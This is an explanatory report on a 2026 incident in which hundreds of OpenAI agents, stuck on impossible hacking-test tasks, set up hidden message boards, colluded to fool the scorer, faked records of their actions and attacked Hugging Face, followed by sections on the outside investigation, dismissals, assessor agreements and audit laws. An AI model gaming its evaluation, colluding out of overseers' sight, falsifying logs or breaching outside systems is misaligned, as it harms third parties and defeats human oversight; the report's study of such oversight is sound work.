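The incident began in July 2026 with a test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI gave each agent a task and meant to keep the agents apart. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages, worked together to fool the scoring software, and eventually attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

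According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

### What METR wanted from an investigation

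On 28 July METR published a proposal for companies to log incidents like this one systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the companies' own investigations in depth.

Some of METR's questions for investigators concern the incident itself: which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others concern the cause: whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause or only the symptom.

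To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, to recreate the situation and vary it. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with an AI classifier, which could show how often models had done similar things in training. METR thought it would also help to remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

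METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and said a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions on METR's list, such as what the agents did and whether they hid it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

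The agreement did not allow the investigators to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have gone further, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

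They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

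The investigators could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers, so they could not recreate the situation with the main model involved. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI planned for two days on site and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped with the cheating but never accessed Hugging Face. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. On that third visit, the investigators also learned that a name appearing throughout the board, which they had taken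 for a phase of some project, usually referred to an agent that was organising much of the work.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The public had assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring software, and less to steal answers. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

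The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators concluded that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

That conclusion is less secure than the counts because the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. They did so because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, though *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share of the activity at only about 5%.

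These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An error like this would make the agents look more honest than they were. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected it.

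On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a separate 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI used the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

Readers who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* were glad to have the report but criticized the terms of the investigation. One asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the attack on the company's own systems. Another refused to call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time, and wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A third defended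 OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the team return when the first data was insufficient.

The investigators admit to some of this pressure. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected their decisions on drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Even so, OpenAI allowed them to publish the scale of the attack, and the public learned of it from them.

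### The dismissals

About five weeks after the report, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on AI safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, the main technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

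Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three fired researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

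Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem was not limited to work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

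The accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have lost his job over his communication with METR, as he says, and OpenAI may sincerely have regarded some of that communication as a breach of its rules. OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private and has not published the messages or documents at issue, so outsiders cannot judge whether the breaches were serious or a pretext. METR declined to comment.

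### Why assessors need staff who can speak

The dismissals can affect later assessments even if OpenAI's account is entirely right. According to Balesni, former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). OpenAI disputed that characterisation. But if the main contact for an outside investigation says he was never told which message broke the rules, cautious colleagues may well avoid messaging outsiders at all.

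Assessors depend on conversations because they can only request a record if they know it exists. Suppose an assessor asks for every alert that a monitoring system raised during a training run, and the company supplies them all. The alerts look reassuring, but an engineer knows that the system was switched off for ten days. The alerts don't show this, so the assessor has no reason to ask about it. If the engineer feels free to mention it, the assessor can ask what happened in those ten days. Otherwise, the assessor may report in good faith that monitoring found little wrong.

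Conversations with employees helped in the Hugging Face investigation too. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreed questions did not cover earlier incidents, but readers learned from this that the July behaviour was not new. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots."

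A company still needs rules, because an employee can accidentally reveal a valuable training method. Clear written guidance on what staff may say would protect the company's secrets and help employees know which conversations are safe.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out general protocols on matters such as secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The four agreements differ considerably:

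| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Publication terms | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | The public |
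| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | Not given | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI and the public |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models | The public, with a full version for a board committee |
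| Goodfire | What do models' internals reveal about faults during training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings published as work progresses | OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can include cheating. METR's work therefore covers how misbehaviour arises in training, one of the subjects missing from the August investigation. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run and under agreed limits on access and resources. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

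Apollo Research's team of six will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine human control, whether demanding tests can provoke them to try, whether any have tried while staff were using them, and whether such a plan would show up in their reasoning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

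Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and its final report will state what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

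The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and the agreement lets Transluce study at least one internal-only model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Goodfire acts more like a technical supplier. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, which may do more for safety than a public report would but gives outsiders less to judge. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining showed some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it later.

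### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish information that rests on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose the engineer who knows that monitoring was off for ten days tells Apollo. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the gap, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish it if it appears there. If the records are unclear or Apollo has no access to them, readers will learn that OpenAI refused an attestation that mattered to the question of detection, but not that monitoring was off.

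One argument for the rule is that employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes know only part of a project. A formal statement also puts the company on record, as METR's assurance checklist did with Anthropic. And because Apollo can disclose a refusal, OpenAI can't silently block a finding.

But OpenAI learns from the request for an attestation that somebody has talked. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and if only three of them knew about the gap, managers could probably guess the source. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied, in a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally.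 Those options help an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an engineer who wants to pass on a warning without the company knowing. The October dismissals also give that engineer a reason to keep quiet.

The investigators in August could include what researchers had told them, subject to OpenAI's right to redact. Apollo has better protection against redaction of unfavourable findings, but must meet a stricter test to include anything it hears from staff.

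### Altman's pledge and the first phase

Altman had publicly promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Before Balesni left, he saw auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in what they could examine. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Balesni writes that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

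The November terms fall short of the pledge, by the ordinary meaning of its words. OpenAI employees can talk to colleagues without approval and use the company's internal messaging system, Slack. Von Arx said that none of the assessors had access to Slack. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The dismissed researchers called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge, and Mother Jones argued that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say on much of its content.

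Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Nobody has the job of looking for required tests that a team skipped, though an employee with ordinary access might notice one, and Apollo could too if the test related to one of its four questions.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It says no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under September's White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from that pledge.

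Starting small is reasonable for something this new. OpenAI needs to find out whether its security works when outsiders are on site, and six weeks is long enough for Transluce to examine a set of tests. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. But Anthropic had given six METR employees much broader access a month earlier, so the lack of a precedent can't explain all the limits OpenAI set.

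The next agreements will help show which reading is right. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information on how the results influence release decisions, but they have not finalised the details. By then Transluce should have published its list of the requests OpenAI refused in the pilot, which readers can compare with the new terms.

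## The White House Accord of September 2026

OpenAI linked its November agreements to a promise it made at the White House seven weeks earlier. On 29 September President Trump invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch, and six of them signed a one-page document with him, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

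### What the six companies agreed

The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
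- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the internal and the outside checkers, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The cybersecurity wording came after AI developers disclosed a series of incidents, which Infosecurity Magazine lists. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

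Banks and listed companies have worked this way for years, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work. But those companies answer to regulators, while no federal agency supervises compliance with the Accord, and it carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and National Law Review explains that it is not legally binding.

### What they left open

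The signatories did not decide who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs or how the auditor should test. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would cover both an accounting firm that inspects records and a nonprofit that tries to break safeguards, although the two would find very different things.

The lack of a standard matters most. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", but under the Accord the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer sets up a monitor that reads 5% of the sessions in which its staff use an unreleased model. The auditor confirms from the logs that the monitor does this and sends its alerts to the right people, so the developer passes. Nobody would notice an agent misbehaving in the other 95% of sessions, but the auditor has no rule under which 5% is too little. The companies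 did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill this gap, but they would then be writing the standard for their own audits.

Nobody outside the company has a right to see the results. National Law Review notes that the public may have to rely on the developer's word that it passed. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but it has no deadline for doing so and no duty to delay a model or tell the government. If the committee ignores a serious finding, the auditor has no one else to report it to unless the contract provides for that.

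### The dates set in December

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump had announced in October. The White House then published the dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company needs | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
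| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan, with a timetable, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make part of the Accord checkable for the first time, since it will be possible to check whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But the order is awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check, and its board committee may meet before the auditor has anything to report. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The early start would be useful if auditors were allowed to criticise the draft standards, though an auditor who helps write them will later be checking some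 of their own work.

Reuters' account of the meeting, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with assessors and may decide that these count. OpenAI's agreements may not be enough, because none of its four assessors is responsible for checking the company's controls as a whole.

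A company that had not begun looking for an auditor by 3 December had four weeks left. Anthropic took about a month to get from its public pledge to an agreement with METR, which it already knew well, and OpenAI took about two months. Companies in a hurry may well choose whichever auditor asks for the least.

### How the administration came to accept outside assessors

Trump had earlier called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax", and his officials distrusted the people most likely to carry out the assessments. David Sacks, the president's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Sacks still advised Trump as co-chair of a council on science and technology, and attended the lunch on 29 September.

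Sacks's word is somewhat fair to tests whose results depend heavily on the method. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, changed enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. The word is much less fair to the kind of work the Accord describes. When a METR employee found new ways past Anthropic's monitoring systems, Anthropic could check each one.

The other complaint was about ideology. Many assessors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to calculate how to do the most good. Many of these followers want to slow AI development because they fear human extinction. Eastland reports that these ties had threatened to make outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump. Eleven days before the Accord, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing groups were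 too close to the leading companies.

Curi gives two examples involving METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field added that the field has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to judging models.

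The two complaints call for different remedies. A consulting firm would have few links to effective altruism but might hope to sell services to the developer or its customers, as Faculty's parent company does with Anthropic's models. A nonprofit that refuses the developers' money avoids that problem but is more likely to employ people who worry about extinction. People can also have personal ties to the developers. Sacks has invested in SpaceX, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and SpaceX now owns one of the six companies that the Accord asks to hire an auditor. Requiring every assessor and adviser to disclose such interests would be more useful than testing their beliefs, but the signatories agreed to neither.

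The administration had begun to change its position before September. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. A framework followed in August, and Fortune reported that several sides complained its rules were unclear. By September the administration also faced public pressure. OpenAI's agents had hacked several organisations, elections were due in November, and in a Quinnipiac University poll more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

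Trump still believed that the companies should police themselves. A White House official had told Curi that the companies understood what was required of them: "These people are not 12-year-olds." The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had apparently moved in the opposite direction from June's order. Under that order the government was to examine the models itself, while under the Accord an auditor chosen by the company examines its controls. The administration therefore became more open to outside assessment without taking a larger role in it.

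The task force may change this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a vice-chair. It began work in mid-October by telling developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI should be ready around February 2027, soon after the Accord's last date.

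### The promises of July 2023

Five of the six companies had made commitments to the White House before. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that xAI never publicly signed.

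The first commitment was to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised testing by their own staff and outsiders, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. Fortune noted at the time that the companies had not said who would audit the technology or hold them to account, and the Accord did not settle either question.

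A year after the first signings, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). Six replied, and all described internal and external red-teaming. The magazine rated this commitment "Good", though its reviewers' main reservation was that independent researchers should have more access. Overall, it found better testing but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the replies, could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

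The rating was generous, because a company could truthfully report outside testing even if that testing was minimal. One of Anthropic's examples was an "initial exploration" of Claude 3.5 by METR. METR left that work off its own list of model evaluations, so it apparently did not consider the work an evaluation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made a more systematic check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if it had published enough to show that it had kept that part of its promise. The average score was 53%. Among the companies that later signed the Accord, the scores were:

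| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise in private got no credit for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and where secrecy is partly justified. Secrecy is harder to justify for red-teaming, because a company can publish a list of the subjects it tested without helping an attacker much. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that their testing had covered all the dangers named in the commitment.

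The scoring also showed that the promises were vague. Two researchers scored every question separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the results, largely because of the wording. A company can usually argue that it has kept a promise if people who have studied the text can't agree on whether it has.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The Accord improves on the 2023 promises in the first two respects, since its December dates add some precision and it concerns only companies that train and deploy frontier models. It is no better on verification, because the companies have not promised to publish anything about their audits. The 2023 promises also weakened once attention moved elsewhere. When FedScoop asked all 16 companies after Trump's election in 2024 whether they would keep their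 promises, only a few explicitly said they would, and Google's delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in 2025.

### What a voluntary promise can do

A promise without penalties can still have legal effects. In an American negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and usual industry practice is evidence of what was reasonable. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had never hired an auditor, the victims' lawyers could point out that the developer's leader had signed a statement calling such audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers. After the signing, Zuckerberg said publicly that the commitments should give people more confidence in the developers' technology, and a company that encourages such confidence but then skips the audit risks FTC action.

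Investors have similar leverage over companies with public shareholders, which have included Anthropic since 19 November. A company that misleads its shareholders about something important may have to compensate them. The main effect on directors would come from the reports. Once a committee has read that a monitor has been off for ten days, its members can't later claim they didn't know, so they have a personal reason to get the problem fixed.

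These effects depend on a company clearly breaking its promise, which is hard to do under the Accord because a developer that hires a friendly firm for a narrow job has still hired an external auditor. Its investors can't see that the job was narrow unless somebody publishes the terms, and a court would probably find out only after the harm, when lawyers could demand the documents. The directors' position could make things worse, since a company that fears a damaging written record has a reason to ask its auditor easier questions.

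Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new regulation while responding to public concern, and the Democratic senator Mark Warner accused Trump of not taking the dangers of AI seriously, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Wang and colleagues had warned that a voluntary pledge can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. There is some historical support for the critics' view. The companies that signed voluntary commitments in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but in 2026 the White House offered a second voluntary set.

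The Accord did not replace a binding federal rule, because none was close in September. Trump had just rejected calls for stronger limits, and Curi found a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon. The realistic short-term alternative was no common promise at all, so an auditor and a board committee at each of six companies is a modest gain. The Accord could still displace a binding rule later, if companies or officials cite it as a reason why Congress needn't legislate.

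The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei went further in an essay of 30 November, arguing that only a law could ensure that every company complied, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He wanted government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test and audit models, and a regulator with the power to ban models that were too dangerous to release.

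## Laws and bills on outside assessment in Europe and the United States

A law can penalise a developer that keeps assessors out, which the White House Accord did not do. By December 2026, few laws included such a penalty. The clearest was an Illinois law that requires yearly audits of the largest developers, but only from 2028. In the EU, outside evaluation was a commitment in a voluntary code. California had set rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and the most ambitious federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill.

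### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

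The Act doesn't specify who must carry out the evaluation. Its introductory notes mention both internal testing and independent external testing, so a developer can comply with the text of the law using only its own staff.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall.

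### What companies promise when they sign the EU's Code

Reports differ on whether Europe requires outside evaluation, largely because the detailed rules are in a separate document from the EU AI Act. That document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk.

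Signatories must therefore have outside evaluations, with two exceptions, but nobody has to sign the Code. The experts who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A developer that hasn't signed can show in another way that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office could accept a method that involves no outsiders.

A signatory can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. The similarity exception makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a model that outsiders have already examined. It is riskier for a model that scores about the same but behaves differently, since METR and Apollo Research found their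 most worrying results by watching models cheat and deceive, behavior that benchmark scores may not show.

The Code allows the exception for a shortage of evaluators only if the signatory has made reasonable efforts to find one. Few organisations can do this work, and a developer that starts asking two weeks before a release may well find all of them busy. A signatory that relies on either exception has to justify it in its report to the AI Office.

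Signatories also owe their evaluators adequate access. The Code's examples include:

- the model's chain of thought
- its activations, the internal signals that pass through the network as it works
- its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next word
- its gradients, which show how a change in the weights would alter the output
- the version with the fewest safety measures.

This is well beyond what most evaluators received in 2025 and reaches the deepest of the three access levels researchers have proposed. But these are examples of adequate access, so a signatory can argue that a particular test needs less. Although OpenAI signed the Code, Apollo could not read the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, while METR could.

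### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't require. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, and it did let METR assess its internal models in early 2026.

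Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, so the AI Office can't fine a signatory merely for failing to hire an evaluator, but it can ask whether the company has still met its duties under the Act. If the company's documents don't provide enough information to decide, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

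This is the strongest power of outside assessment now in force in Europe or the United States, since the developer can't choose the assessor, refuse entry or veto the findings. The Commission can decide when to use it and doesn't have to check developers routinely, so a developer that never attracts the AI Office's suspicion may never be assessed by its experts.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

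When these developers release a model, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments and describe the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) puts it. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

An earlier draft included annual audits in which independent third parties would have checked whether developers followed the safety rules, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. The legislature removed the audits before passing the bill.

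The remaining disclosure can embarrass a company that kept outside assessors away, but it reveals little about the quality of an assessment. For example, OpenAI could truthfully report that SecureBio had tested GPT-6 Astra without mentioning how short the test was.

### California's rules for auditors

California's AI auditing rules come from two statutes, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California.

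A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An outside check of whether Anthropic follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify, but a test of how well a model answers questions about viruses probably would not. Much of the testing that METR and SecureBio do may therefore fall outside the statute.

Registered auditors must be free of financial and other interests that could affect their judgement, and they can't audit their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit at the company being audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This rule partly covers recent employment, which Bak-Coleman found to be a gap in AEF-1.

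Lawmakers dropped a 12-month ban on auditors working for a company after auditing it. The final version, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out, only forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job with the company days after signing a favourable report. The auditor gives the report to the company, so the public may never see it.

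SB 813 adds a higher, optional grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. It may charge the developer a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

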